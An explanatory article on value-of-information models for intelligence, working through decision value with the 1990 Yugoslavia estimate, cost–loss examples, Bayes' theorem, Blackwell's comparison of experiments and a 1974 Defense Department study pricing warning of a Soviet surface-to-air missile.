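# Value-of-information models for measuring the decision worth of intelligence

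## Three ways to judge intelligence, and what decision value means

Governments gather intelligence so that officials and commanders can make better choices. Value-of-information models quantify that improvement. They come from decision analysis, the study of how to choose well when the outcome is uncertain. In these models, a report's value is the amount it adds to the expected result of a choice. A report that could not change any choice has a value of zero, however accurate it is. Analysts have tried the method on real intelligence problems since the 1970s, though agencies seldom use it.

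Intelligence work divides roughly among three groups. Collectors gather raw material through photographs, intercepted communications and human sources. Analysts work out what the material means and what may happen next. Consumers, the officials and commanders who receive the result, decide what to do. Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* gives an example from his years running the CIA's Office of National Estimates. A reconnaissance aircraft photographs a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway. An analyst looks at the parked aircraft and support buildings, judges that the field is almost certainly military, and adds that its owners will probably lengthen the runway sooner or later. The consumer then decides whether to do anything about it.

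### The Yugoslavia estimate of 1990

On 18 October 1990, the US intelligence agencies issued the Director of Central Intelligence's *Yugoslavia Transformed* (1990), a National Intelligence Estimate. These estimates are joint forecasts that the agencies' representatives review line by line before approving. *Unheeded Warning of War* (Treverton and Miles, 2015), a study for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, reconstructs how this one was produced. Marten van Heuven, then the National Intelligence Officer for Europe, commissioned it after a conference of government and outside experts identified Yugoslavia as at risk of chaos and civil war. The first drafter concluded that the Yugoslavs would muddle through because collapse was too dark a prospect for them to allow. Van Heuven, who had visited Belgrade in the meantime, did not believe this and gave the job to someone else. The agencies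 approved the much bleaker second version without a dissenting footnote.

Its drafters forecast that Yugoslavia would cease to function as a federal state within one year and would probably dissolve within two, and that economic reform would not prevent the breakup. They expected a long armed uprising by Albanians in Kosovo and bitter violence between communities elsewhere, but thought a full-scale war between the republics unlikely. They also judged that the United States and its allies could do little to hold the country together.

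The main forecast proved correct. Slovenia and Croatia declared independence on 25 June 1991, eight months after the estimate appeared, and by January 1992 the federal state had ceased to exist, according to the State Department's *The Breakup of Yugoslavia, 1990–1992*. US policy did not change. Four days before the declarations, Secretary of State James Baker warned in Belgrade of the tragic consequences of a breakup and ruled out recognizing Slovenia. The State Department history quotes Thomas Shreeve, who studied the case for the National Defense University in 2003, as finding that the estimate was sound, prescient and well written but had "almost no impact on US policy".

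### Three tests

Agencies have three ways to judge a piece of analysis, and the Yugoslavia estimate does well on two and badly on the third. Riehle (2025) makes this point in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, drawing on more than thirty years as a US counterintelligence analyst.

One way to judge intelligence is to check the report against tradecraft standards, the rules on how to source, argue and write an assessment. The current US rules are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty, keep evidence apart from assumption, consider alternatives and argue clearly, and the agencies grade reports on whether they do. The first version of the directive dates from 2007, so nobody graded the 1990 estimate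 against it, but Riehle thinks it would have scored well on most counts. It might have lost marks on the standard that calls for relevance to the customer and attention to implications. Treverton and Miles fault the drafters for leaving out what a breakup would mean for US interests, which the previous estimate on the country, in 1983, had covered. A grader can apply this test on the day a report comes out, but a careful, well-argued report can still be wrong.

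The next test is accuracy, where the estimate did slightly worse than its reputation suggests. Riehle lists the Kosovo uprising among the things it foresaw "with prescient accuracy", but large-scale violence did not come to Kosovo until 1998, long after the two years the estimate covered. Treverton and Miles count this as the drafters' main error and trace a second one to it. The drafters assumed that Serbian forces would be tied down in Kosovo and so could not fight an organised war elsewhere. Because Kosovo was quiet, those forces were free, and the war in Croatia followed in 1991.

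Whether the drafters were wrong to call a war between the republics unlikely depends on what "unlikely" means. A probability expresses how likely something is as a number from 0 (it cannot happen) to 1 (it is certain), so 0.25, or 25 percent, means that it should happen about one time in four. Kent proposed that intelligence writers tie their words to such numbers. On his scale "probable" stood for about 75 percent, give or take 12, and "unlikely" for about 25 percent. If the drafters of 1990 meant "unlikely" in that sense, they gave the war about a one-in-four chance, and the fact that it occurred cannot by itself show that they had the odds wrong. Testing the odds would take many forecasts of the same strength, to see whether the events happened about a quarter of the time.

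Kent had learned the need for numbers from an earlier estimate on the same country. In March 1951 his office wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked him what odds that meant, Kent had in mind about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official and his colleagues had read the phrase as much lower odds. Kent then asked the members of the board that had approved the wording, and their figures ran from 20 percent to 80 percent. Because the members had not agreed on the odds, the estimate gave anyone judging its accuracy later very little to check, and gave a reader who had to act on it in 1951 even less to go on.

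The last test, which Riehle calls the most crucial, is whether the report affected a decision. It is also the hardest to apply. Riehle once sent a consumer an assessment and within days saw an operation that matched what he had written, but he never learned whether his assessment had caused it. Harold Ford, in *Estimative Intelligence*, thought that nobody could say US policy at any given time rested directly on national estimates, and that their effect varied from case to case. Van Heuven, introducing the declassified Yugoslavia estimates, found their effect on policy hard to judge even with hindsight.

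The answer is fairly clear for the 1990 estimate at least, and Treverton and Miles interviewed many of the people who could explain it. Senior officials were preparing for war with Iraq and watching the Soviet Union break up. Two of them, Brent Scowcroft and Lawrence Eagleburger, had served in Belgrade and were reluctant to hear that the country they knew was finished. European governments had asked Washington to leave the matter to them. The drafters also suggested no course of action. David Gompert, who handled Europe on the National Security Council staff, said that he had needed "some course of action the consequences of which would not be horrible". James Dobbins, then acting head of the State Department's European bureau, thought that a warning without any pressure points in it might as well go "straight to the outbox". Van Heuven thought this unfair. The drafters' job, he said, was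 not to measure the administration's policy, and a paper that tried to would probably have lost its unanimity.

### Decision value

Van Heuven and the officials disagree about whose job it was to connect the forecast to a choice. Decision value is the amount by which a report or tool improves the expected result of the choice it informs, compared with choosing without it. That amount is above zero only if the report can move the consumer from one option to a better one.

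From the summer of 1990, European governments urged Washington to hold off on Yugoslavia, at least until the Serbian elections in December. The National Security Council staff could press the matter anyway or wait. They chose to wait and kept waiting after the estimate arrived, so it had no value to that choice. Either they failed to act on it, or they had no better option. Robert Hutchings, one of the officials who agreed to wait, later called it a mistake, and he thought the estimate's drafters should have followed the forecast with scenarios for managing a breakup. If he was right, a better option existed and the government wasted a valuable warning. Robert Gates, then Scowcroft's deputy, saw almost no potential for the United States to fix the conflict, and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney did not think the region vital enough to justify military intervention. If they were right, no forecast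 of the breakup, however precise, could have been worth much to Washington, because the best policy would have been the same without it.

So people who agree completely about the quality of the analysis can still disagree about its decision value, because they disagree about the options and how much each outcome matters. This is awkward for an agency that wants to grade its analysts. I think the real dispute over the 1990 estimate is also about the options and the importance of each outcome.

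Consumer satisfaction is a different quantity, but agencies often measure it instead because they have ways to do so. They attach feedback forms to their reports, asking whether the reader found them timely and useful, and they interview senior readers every year. Riehle notes that few readers fill in the forms, and that those who do tend to be the most pleased or the most annoyed. Even a full set of replies would not show how much the reports were worth, because a reader may enjoy a report that only confirms what he already intends to do and resent one that ought to change his mind. By Van Heuven's account, policy officials greeted the Yugoslavia estimate with disdain, so it would have done poorly on a satisfaction survey whether or not the warning was worth having.

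Influence is closer to decision value, and easier to confuse with it. From 1955 into the 1960s, the CIA compiled quarterly lists of the estimates that had contributed to national security policy papers. Riehle cites a July 1958 estimate of how other countries would react if the United States used nuclear weapons in a limited war in the Far East, which contributed to parts of that year's basic policy paper. The list is good evidence that officials used the estimate, but it doesn't show whether the estimate improved the policy.

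A report that leads to a worse decision can have a large influence and negative value. The obvious candidate is the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which researchers at the National Intelligence University describe as the flawed analysis that preceded the 2003 war and a fruitless search for the weapons. How much it influenced anyone is debatable, but any officials or legislators it persuaded to support a war they would otherwise have judged a mistake would have been better off without it.

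Even accurate intelligence can do harm. Warren Zimmermann, the US ambassador in Belgrade in 1990, worried that the flat judgment that nothing could be done would discourage American efforts to prevent the worst. If it had, and if those efforts had stood a chance, an accurate forecast would have done harm.

### Before the event and after it

The word "expected" in the definition of decision value has a technical meaning. The expected value of an option is the average of its possible results, with each result weighted by its probability. A ticket with a 10 percent chance of winning 50 dollars and a 90 percent chance of winning nothing has an expected value of 5 dollars (0.10 × 50 + 0.90 × 0). Winnings from many such tickets would average about 5 dollars each, though no single ticket pays that amount.

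An exchange in Estonia in 2018 shows how this affects the way people judge intelligence. Riehle recounts that General Martin Herem told his chief of intelligence, "Failure is written into your job description." If the intelligence staff warn of war, the armed forces mobilise, and if no war comes, people will blame the staff for a false alarm. People will also blame them if they stay silent and war comes.

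Suppose, to illustrate the dilemma with invented numbers, that all losses are measured on one scale. An invasion causes a loss of 100 if it catches the country unprepared and 40 if it meets a mobilised army, and mobilising causes a loss of 10 whether or not anyone attacks. The general thinks the chance of war is 5 percent, and a warning he trusts raises his estimate to 30 percent.

| Option | Loss if war comes | Loss if no war comes | Expected loss at 5% | Expected loss at 30% |
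|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Mobilise | 50 | 10 | 12 | 22 |

Without the warning he waits, because the expected loss is 5 if he waits and 12 if he mobilises. With the warning he mobilises, because the expected loss is now 22 if he mobilises and 30 if he waits. When he acts on the warning, its expected value is therefore 8 (30 minus 22).

The warning's realised value is the difference it turns out to have made once events have run their course. If war comes, the warning saves the general 50. If no war comes, it leaves him 10 worse off. Weighted by their probabilities, these outcomes average 8, since 30 percent of 50 less 70 percent of 10 is 8. Anyone who judges the staff by results will see a false alarm after seven such warnings in ten, although the general was right to act on every one. A careless guess, on the other hand, can turn out very well in a single case.

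The figure of 8 also assumes that the warning has already arrived. Someone deciding whether to pay for a source needs the value of information, which is the same quantity calculated in advance and must include the days when the source has nothing to report.

Realised value can't be observed directly, even though it concerns what happened, because it compares what happened with what would have been decided, and what would have followed, without the report. Riehle points out that mobilisation may dissuade the enemy from attacking. In that case, the warning led to a mobilisation that cost 10 and prevented an invasion that would have cost 100, but the general's accounts will record only the cost of mobilising.

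## How the value of a piece of information is calculated

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of an attack on an air base tonight. The base commander can order an alert, which costs 20 and prevents all damage, or do nothing, in which case an attack costs 100. The units don't matter as long as every figure uses the same ones.

With no further information, she does nothing, because waiting has an expected cost of 10 (10 percent of 100), while an alert costs 20 whether or not anyone attacks.

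Suppose she has an informant who always knows whether an attack is coming and always tells her in time. One time in ten he reports an attack, and she spends 20 on the alert. The rest of the time she spends nothing. Her expected cost falls from 10 to 2, so the informant is worth 8 to her. This is the value of perfect information. No real source on the question can be worth more, and an analyst can calculate this limit before knowing anything about the available sources.

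Information can also save money by letting someone skip a precaution. *The Value of Information in War* (Savage, 2023) describes someone deciding whether to buy a 25-dollar umbrella to protect a 500-dollar suit when the chance of heavy rain is 10 percent. Going without the umbrella has an expected cost of 50 dollars, so buying it is the sensible default. A friend who knew tomorrow's weather for certain would save the buyer 25 dollars nine times in ten, so the friend's advice is worth 22.50 dollars.

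### The formula and its origins

The value of a piece of information is the expected result of the best choice with it, minus the expected result of the best choice without it:

V = Σₘ P(m) · maxₐ E[u(a, s) | m] − maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

Here *a* is an option, *s* is the state of the world (attack or no attack), and *u(a, s)* is the result of choosing *a* when *s* is the case. E is the expected value, *m* is a message the source might send, and P(*m*) is its probability. The last term is the best average result that any option gives on present beliefs. For the first term, the best option is chosen separately for each message, using the probabilities that hold once that message has arrived. The results are then averaged over the messages, because nobody knows in advance which one will come. The commander's costs count as negative results, so V = −2 − (−10) = 8.

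V can't be negative, because the consumer could always ignore the message and do what she would have done anyway. Choosing the best action after each message must therefore do at least as well on average. Chavas and Pope (1984), in *Information*, reach the same result for any free information that arrives before a choice. The argument assumes that the consumer knows how far to trust the message, and that nobody else behaves differently because she has it.

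Savage credits the theory to Ronald Howard, a Stanford professor who published *Information Value Theory* in 1966. Howard's paper popularised the name, but the calculation is older. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer of Harvard set it out in a 1961 textbook, *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, and in 1951 the mathematician David Blackwell worked out how to compare two sources of evidence by the decisions they support. Meteorologists started even earlier with the cost–loss model, which Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces to a 1922 paper by Ångström. Its user either pays a cost C for protection or risks a loss L. The commander faces the same choice, with C = 20 and L = 100.

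The simplest cost–loss model assumes that the user cares only about the long-run average expense. If the commander thinks that losing the whole base would be far more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth of it, an analyst can replace the costs with utilities, which are numbers scaled to show how bad she thinks each outcome is. The rest of the calculation stays the same. In *Economics of Inquiring, Communicating, Deciding* (1968), the economist Jacob Marschak pointed out that the last step, subtracting the price of the source, is a difficulty because it treats utility as though it added up like dollars. He said that economists object to this in theory but do it themselves when they give practical advice.

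### A source that makes mistakes

Real informants make mistakes. Suppose the commander's informant warns her before 80 percent of attacks (his hit rate) and on 10 percent of the nights when no attack is coming (his false-alarm rate). Over 1,000 nights like this one, his record would be as follows.

| | Attack | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| He warns | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| He stays silent | 20 | 810 | 830 |
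| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

To use his warnings, she needs to know how likely an attack is after he has given one. The hit rate doesn't measure this, but she can calculate it from the table. Of the 170 nights with a warning, 80 bring an attack, so the chance of an attack after a warning is 47 percent. Without a warning it is 2.4 percent, since 20 of the other 830 nights bring an attack.

Bayes' theorem is the general rule for this step. If *p* is the probability of an attack before the report, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

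P(attack | warning) = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

which here is 0.08 / 0.17, or 47 percent. Statisticians call *p* the prior probability and the result the posterior probability.

She then compares each posterior with her decision threshold. An alert costs 20 and waiting costs 100 times the probability of an attack, so an alert is better when that probability is above 20 percent. In the cost–loss model the threshold is always C divided by L. The probability is well above the threshold after a warning and well below it after silence, so she orders an alert only when he warns. Over the 1,000 nights she pays for 170 alerts (3,400) and suffers 20 surprise attacks (2,000). That averages 5.4 a night, compared with 10 without him, so his information is worth 4.6 a night.

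All of that value comes from the nights when he warns, because on other nights she does what she would have done anyway. When he warns, waiting would have an expected cost of 47 and she pays 20 instead, a gain of about 27. He warns on only 17 percent of nights, so the average gain is 4.6 per night.

If his false-alarm rate rises to 40 percent and everything else stays the same, he still warns before 80 attacks in 1,000 nights, but he also warns on 360 quiet nights. The chance of attack after a warning is then only 18 percent (80 out of 440), which is nearly double the prior but still below her threshold. She should wait whatever he tells her, so his information is worth nothing to her.

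The informant is worth 8H − 18F to this commander, or zero if that is negative, where H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. A hit saves 80 by replacing a loss of 100 with a cost of 20, and attacks come on 10 percent of nights, so a perfect hit rate would be worth 8. A false alarm wastes 20, and the other 90 percent of nights are quiet, so an informant who always raised false alarms on those nights would lose her 18. A one-point change in the false-alarm rate therefore matters more than twice as much to her as a one-point change in the hit rate.

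The informant's value is certain to be at least zero only if she knows his error rates. If she believes that his false-alarm rate is 10 percent when it is really 40 percent, she will order an alert at every warning and lose an average of 10.8 a night, which is worse than having no informant. A report like the 2002 Iraq estimate can have negative value in the same way, even though the formula never gives a negative answer, because the formula applies only to a consumer who trusts the source exactly as much as it deserves.

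Analysts seldom have a count of 1,000 nights, so they usually have to estimate the probabilities by judgment. *Handbook for Decisions Analysis* (Barclay, Brown and Kelly, 1977), written for the US Defense Department's research agency, shows how to do this with an invented crisis over Cyprus. The US commander in Europe may get three hours' notice to evacuate American civilians from Cyprus alone or from Cyprus, Greece and Turkey. His primary decision is whether to adopt a high, medium or low state of readiness, but he must first decide how much effort to spend on collecting intelligence. The handbook's rule is that the net value of collection equals the expected improvement in the primary decision minus the cost of collecting.

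His expert starts with a 5 percent chance of the large evacuation, 55 percent for Cyprus alone and 40 percent for none. With those probabilities, medium readiness has the lowest expected cost, at 13 million dollars. The expert then judges how likely heavy military activity would be if a large evacuation were coming, which is easier than judging how likely a large evacuation is given heavy activity. Bayes' theorem converts the first probability into the second. The calculation has to account for both how accurately the collectors report activity, such as fleet movements and cancelled leave, and how well that activity indicates what the Joint Chiefs of Staff will order. The heaviest collection effort reports high activity correctly 90 percent of the time and the lightest 81 percent.

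Applying Bayes' theorem nearly eliminates the gap between the two efforts. A report of high activity raises the chance of the large evacuation from 5 percent to 8.7 percent under the heaviest effort and to 8.5 percent under the lightest. Even collectors who never misread the activity could raise it only to 9.8 percent, because the expert thinks high activity is also likely (60 percent) when only Cyprus is in danger. Better collection makes reports of activity more accurate, but most of the uncertainty is about how well activity predicts the order to evacuate.

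### Why the more accurate source can be worth less

Suppose another informant tells the base commander "no attack" every night without looking. He is right 90 percent of the time. The informant with the 80 percent hit rate and 10 percent false-alarm rate is right 89 percent of the time. The table compares the two informants.

| Informant | Reports that are right | Chance of attack after a warning | Expected cost per night | Worth |
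|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infallible | 100% | 100% | 2 | 8 |
| 80% hits, 10% false alarms | 89% | 47% | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| 80% hits, 40% false alarms | 62% | 18% | 10 | 0 |
| Always reports "no attack" | 90% | He never warns | 10 | 0 |

The informant who never warns is slightly more accurate but useless. The percentage of correct reports treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equal errors, but a missed attack adds 80 to the commander's avoidable losses and a false alarm adds 20. The percentage also includes correct reports of quiet nights, which are easy to make when nine nights in ten are quiet.

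A dispute over how to measure the value of forecasts began in 1884, when Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of his experimental tornado forecasts. Murphy (1996) reconstructs the figures in *The Finley Affair*. Finley made 2,803 forecasts that spring for districts of the central and eastern United States, and 96.6 percent of them were right. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who always wrote "no tornado", without studying the weather, would have scored 98.2 percent.

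Finley's forecasts were still worth something to some people. He predicted tornadoes 100 times and was right 28 times, and tornadoes came in 23 of the 2,703 cases when he predicted none. If those frequencies held in future, his forecasts would help anyone whose cost of taking shelter was between about 0.9 percent and 28 percent of the loss from being caught. People below that range should take shelter every day, and people above it should never take shelter, whatever he predicted. Gilbert's lazy forecaster, who never predicts a tornado, would help nobody.

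That November, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed a formula for the average profit per prediction, which Murphy thinks may be the first mathematical treatment of what a weather forecast is worth. Peirce also proposed a skill score equal to the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, on which Finley scored 0.523. Richardson shows that this score is also the largest share of the value of perfect information that any user can get from a yes-or-no forecast. The commander's better informant scores 0.7, so he could provide at most 70 percent of the value of an infallible one. The commander gets 57.5 percent (4.6 out of 8). A commander whose alerts cost 10 would get the full 70 percent, because her threshold would equal the 10 percent base rate.

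Allan Murphy, the meteorologist who wrote that history, had distinguished a forecast's consistency, quality and value in a 1993 essay, *What Is a Good Forecast?* A forecast has consistency if it matches what the forecaster believes, quality if it matches what then happens, and value if it leaves its users better off. Kent's 1951 estimate failed on consistency because one phrase stood for very different private odds. Quality is the accuracy test from the Yugoslavia case, and value is decision value. A verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, gives a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season as an example of high quality and little value.

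Murphy also warned that value need not rise with quality when quality is measured by a single score. With the two informants, moving from 89 to 90 percent correct can reduce the value from 4.6 to zero, because the score leaves out which kind of error each man makes.

### The same report for different consumers

The value of a source also depends on the costs its user faces. With the informant who has an 80 percent hit rate and a 10 percent false-alarm rate, the chance of attack is 47 percent if he gives a warning and 2.4 percent if he is silent. If an alert cost 50 instead of 20, the threshold for ordering one would be 50 percent, and even his warning would not justify it. If an alert cost 2, the threshold would be 2 percent, and the commander should order one even if the informant was silent. In both cases the informant would be worth nothing because his report would not change the decision.

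Richardson found this pattern in forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, where he worked. He examined five-day forecasts of more than a millimetre of rain in a day for the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02. A yes-or-no forecast gave users with a threshold of about 0.3 up to 40 percent of the value of perfect information. Users with thresholds below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no value from it. He also lists the few real thresholds that researchers had estimated, all of them too low for a user to have gained anything from the yes-or-no rain forecast: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard growers, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads.

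The Centre also ran its model many times from slightly different starting points and turned the spread of results into a probability of rain. Every user who could gain from the yes-or-no forecast gained more from the probability, and a much wider range of users gained something. Users can apply their own threshold to a probability instead of relying on the one built into a yes-or-no forecast, which is usually the forecaster's. This works only if the forecasts are reliable, meaning, for example, that it rains about 30 percent of the time when the forecast is 30 percent.

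The cost–loss model gives a stronger argument for using numbers in intelligence than Kent's, which was that they help analysts to be understood. An analyst who writes only "we warn of an attack" has made part of the consumer's decision, using costs that may not be the consumer's. The Australian guide notes that a forecaster may reasonably predict fog at airports too often, because a missed fog is so expensive. A stated probability would give the airport the same protection without requiring the forecaster to say anything he did not believe.

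### When one source is better for everyone

*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) works out when one source can be called better than another in general, even if the value of a source depends on the consumer. It treats any source of evidence as an experiment, defined by how likely each result is in each state of the world. One experiment is more informative than another if, for every possible decision problem, a person who has it can achieve any expected losses achievable with the other. This definition covers every set of options and every scale of losses, so nobody could check it case by case.

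He connected it to a condition that is much easier to check. One experiment is *sufficient* for another if someone could reproduce the second's results by randomly scrambling the first's, without knowing the truth, which makes the second an inferior, garbled copy of the first.

Suppose the commander's informant passes his warnings through a clerk who loses one in four. The warnings that reach the commander have a hit rate of 60 percent and a false-alarm rate of 7.5 percent. The clerk's version gives fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. By Blackwell's condition, no commander, whatever his costs, could do better with it than with the original, because the clerk only loses information. For this commander, the clerk's version is worth 3.45, three quarters of the original's 4.6.

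Garbling a source can't make it more valuable, because a person with the original messages could always garble them herself. It is harder to prove that if one source is at least as good as another for every decision problem, then the other must be a garbled copy of it. Blackwell proved this in 1951 for problems with two possible states, such as attack and no attack, and left the general case open. Sherman and Stein then proved it for sources with finitely many possible messages, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof that removed this restriction. The result is now named after all three. Van Rooyen (2025), in *On Experiments*, offers a streamlined proof.

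When there are two states and a source either warns or stays silent, one source is at least as good as another for everyone if its warning is at least as strong a sign of attack and its silence is at least as strong a sign of safety. The strength of a warning is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. It is 8 for the informant, and still 8 when his warnings pass through the clerk, who loses the same share of true and false ones. But the chance of attack after silence is 4.6 percent through the clerk and 2.4 percent directly from the informant, so the informant is the better source.

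In many pairs of sources, neither passes the test against the other. Suppose a nervous informant warns before every attack but also on 40 percent of quiet nights. If he is silent, no attack is coming, but if he warns, the chance of attack is only 22 percent. He is worth 0.8 to the commander whose alerts cost 20, while the steadier informant is worth 4.6. If her alerts cost only 5, he would be worth 2.7 and the steadier informant 2.15. An agency choosing between them therefore needs to know what an alert costs as well as how accurate each informant is.

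Marschak used barometers to show that the better of two information sources can depend on how bad the user considers each outcome. He had to decide whether to fly west for an appointment, and he put the chance of deadly weather at 10 percent. One barometer gives the right reading 80 percent of the time, whatever the weather will be. Another always shows high pressure before good weather but is equally likely to show high or low before deadly weather. Marschak calculated that he should use the 80 percent barometer as long as missing the appointment was less than one seventh as bad as dying, which he said was surely true for him.

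His arithmetic is right, but he chose between the barometers without comparing them with staying at home. After a high reading on the 80 percent barometer, the chance of deadly weather is still 2.7 percent. Flying after that reading makes sense only if missing the appointment is more than one thirty-seventh as bad as dying. Most people would stay at home whatever the reading, so both barometers are worth nothing to them.

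### Why small improvements can be worth nothing

Improving a poor source may not help the commander until the source becomes fairly good. Suppose an informant is equally reliable on both kinds of night, so that 60 percent reliability means a hit rate of 60 percent and a false-alarm rate of 40 percent.

| Reliability | Chance of attack after a warning | Worth to the commander |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0 |
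| 60% | 14% | 0 |
| 65% | 17% | 0 |
| 70% | 21% | 0.2 |
| 80% | 31% | 2.8 |
| 90% | 50% | 5.4 |
| 100% | 100% | 8 |

An informant who is 50 percent reliable is no more informative than a coin toss. Raising his reliability to 69 percent would be worth nothing to her, because even after he gave a warning, the chance of attack would still be below 20 percent. Beyond that, each additional percentage point is worth 0.26. A small improvement can therefore be worth nothing even when a larger one would be valuable.

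The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that this happens much more widely. Under their conditions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. Since information never has negative value, a source that is useful at all must bring increasing returns over some range. The zero marginal value holds even when the options are not all-or-nothing. A commander who could choose any number of guards would change the number slightly after a slightly informative report. But near the best number, a small change makes almost no difference to the expected result, so the report would be worth almost nothing.

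Economists have since debated the conditions for this result. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, point out that the original result assumed a finite number of states and possible signals, which rules out most studies of how much information to buy. They found conditions under which it holds more generally. De Lara and Gilotte (2007), in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, found a sufficient condition that depends only on the information source. If the source meets this condition, the first small amount of information is worth nothing to any decision-maker. Otherwise, it is worth something to at least one.

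Two changes to the alert example show how the result can fail. First, if the chance of attack were 20 percent instead of 10, the commander would be exactly at her threshold, and any report would move her to one side of it. An informant who was 51 percent reliable would already be worth 0.32. The second change is to improve how often the informant can report instead of how reliable he is. If the chance of attack is again 10 percent and the infallible informant can reach a telephone only on some nights, he is worth 8 on those nights and nothing on the others. Each extra percentage point of nights is therefore worth 0.08, from the first to the last.

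So it matters whether "a little information" means a faint clue every night or a conclusive one on rare nights. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, proves a general version of this. Under one natural measure of the amount of information, its value never shows increasing returns, while under another, chosen to be unfavourable, it almost always does. Radner and Stiglitz's result is therefore a reason to be wary of buying slightly better reports on a question where the consumer already has a firm preference, but not a reason to avoid paying for a source that rarely reports but would be decisive when it did.

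### Why entropy does not measure value

Claude Shannon's theory of communication provides a measure of information that takes no account of decisions. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, which are roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed on average to remove it. A report's information content is the amount by which it reduces entropy. This measure is an appealing shortcut because calculating it requires only probabilities, not a commander's judgment of how burdensome an alert would be.

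Marschak objected that the number of bits in a piece of information does not measure its value. Suppose a bride's dress is equally likely to be long or short, and equally likely to be white or not. Learning both facts takes two yes-or-no questions, so the answer contains two bits. Learning whether the price of your shares will rise or fall takes one question, so the answer contains only one bit. But if you stood to double or lose your fortune on those shares, you would rather know about the price.

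The shortcut also fails when every report concerns the same question. The commander's informant with 80 percent hits and 10 percent false alarms provides 0.16 bits a night. An informant who warned before every attack and on 25 percent of quiet nights would provide 0.18 bits but be worth only 3.5 to her, compared with 4.6 for the first informant. Even the informant with the 40 percent false-alarm rate, whom she should ignore, provides about 0.04 bits.

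More uncertainty does not always make information more valuable. The commander would be most uncertain if the chance of attack were 50 percent, and perfect information would then be worth 10 to her. At 20 percent she would be less uncertain, but perfect information would be worth 16 because she would find it hardest to choose. Chavas and Pope cite a more general finding by Gould and Hess that an increase in risk can reduce the value of information.

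Entropy does help measure what agencies pay to transmit information. Marschak compared this to shipping, where a gallon of whisky is worth more than a gallon of petrol but carrying either a mile costs about the same. Similarly, the cost of sending a satellite image to the ground depends largely on its number of bits, whether it shows an empty desert or an army on the move.

There is one known case in which the gain in utility from a message equals the information it carries in bits. Chavas and Pope attribute it to Kenneth Arrow, who studied competitive markets in which each trader's utility rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount. The commander's problem is nothing like this, since she has two options and a fixed cost for each.

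## A 1974 attempt to price intelligence on a Soviet missile, and the data it needed

The base commander can price her informant because she knows the odds of an attack, the costs and his error rates. Officials who pay for real intelligence seldom know any such figures. In 1973 a Virginia consulting firm, Decisions and Designs, tried to estimate them for a possible new Soviet anti-aircraft missile. It was working for the Defense Department's research arm, the Advanced Research Projects Agency. The firm's staff also wrote the handbook that contains the Cyprus evacuation example.

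At the time, US officials divided the intelligence budget by experience and judgment. Officials at each level approved, changed or dropped programmes, usually without formally comparing costs and benefits. They knew what a programme cost but had no good measure of what it was worth. According to a Nixon-era Pentagon paper, since published by the State Department, Defense intelligence did not know how little information would be enough to meet a stated requirement.

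Kelly, Peterson and colleagues (1974), in *Decision Theory Research*, started from the premise that "intelligence has utility only to the degree that it improves decision making", so they first picked six areas of defence policy in which senior officials depended on intelligence, such as military strategy for the Middle East. The area they worked out in detail was keeping the existing US nuclear forces effective. They listed six Soviet developments that would force a decision in that area, among them a better attack submarine and a large mobile missile. They used another, a new surface-to-air missile (SAM) that could shoot down US bombers, to explain the method.

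### The missile model

US war planners regularly calculated how much damage their forces could expect to do. For example, they might estimate how much of the target list 200 bombers carrying 1,000 weapons would destroy. A new Soviet surface-to-air missile would lower that figure. With enough notice, the United States could buy countermeasures in an orderly way and lose little. If the missile came as a surprise, it would have to pay for a crash programme and have a weaker bomber force in the meantime. A good warning is worth roughly the difference between these two outcomes.

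Warnings can fail in several ways, and the team wanted to allow for them. Analysts might be right about the missile but unable to convince the officials who pay for countermeasures, or they might be right too late. Officials might believe the warning and still decide, for political or budgetary reasons, to live with the risk. Analysts might also report a missile that did not exist, and the government would then waste money on it. The team turned all this into six questions:

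1. Will the Soviets make a major effort to develop a new SAM?
2. If they do, will they succeed?
3. How well will the missile work against US bombers?
4. How timely and accurate will US intelligence be?
5. Will the decision-maker believe it?
6. What will he do about it?

The questions follow the order in which events would happen. The team started with the missile and asked how likely US intelligence was to notice it. In a textbook analysis, experts would start with the intelligence report and estimate how likely the missile was given that report, which they find hard to judge. The handbook's expert on Cyprus also used the team's approach.

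In November 1973 the team put the questions to analysts and collection experts from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. The participants reached general agreement in two half-day sessions. They put the chance of a major Soviet effort in the coming year at 15 percent, and the chance that such an effort would succeed at 80 percent. They were 85 percent confident that US intelligence would detect the missile and convince the decision-makers. These figures implied a 12 percent chance that the Soviets would make a major effort and produce a new missile, and a 1.8 percent chance that they would do so without an effective warning.

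The team filled in preliminary values before asking the analysts to correct them, which may have biased the analysts' answers toward the firm's. The firm's staff, who included retired Air Force generals, also did much of the work on the last question, about how officials would react.

The team measured every outcome against the best possible US response, which they set at zero. On that scale, the expected cost of the missile threat was about $160 million over four or five years. This is the average loss from responding less well than the United States could have, so it is also the most that any further improvement in intelligence on this missile, and in the response to it, could be worth.

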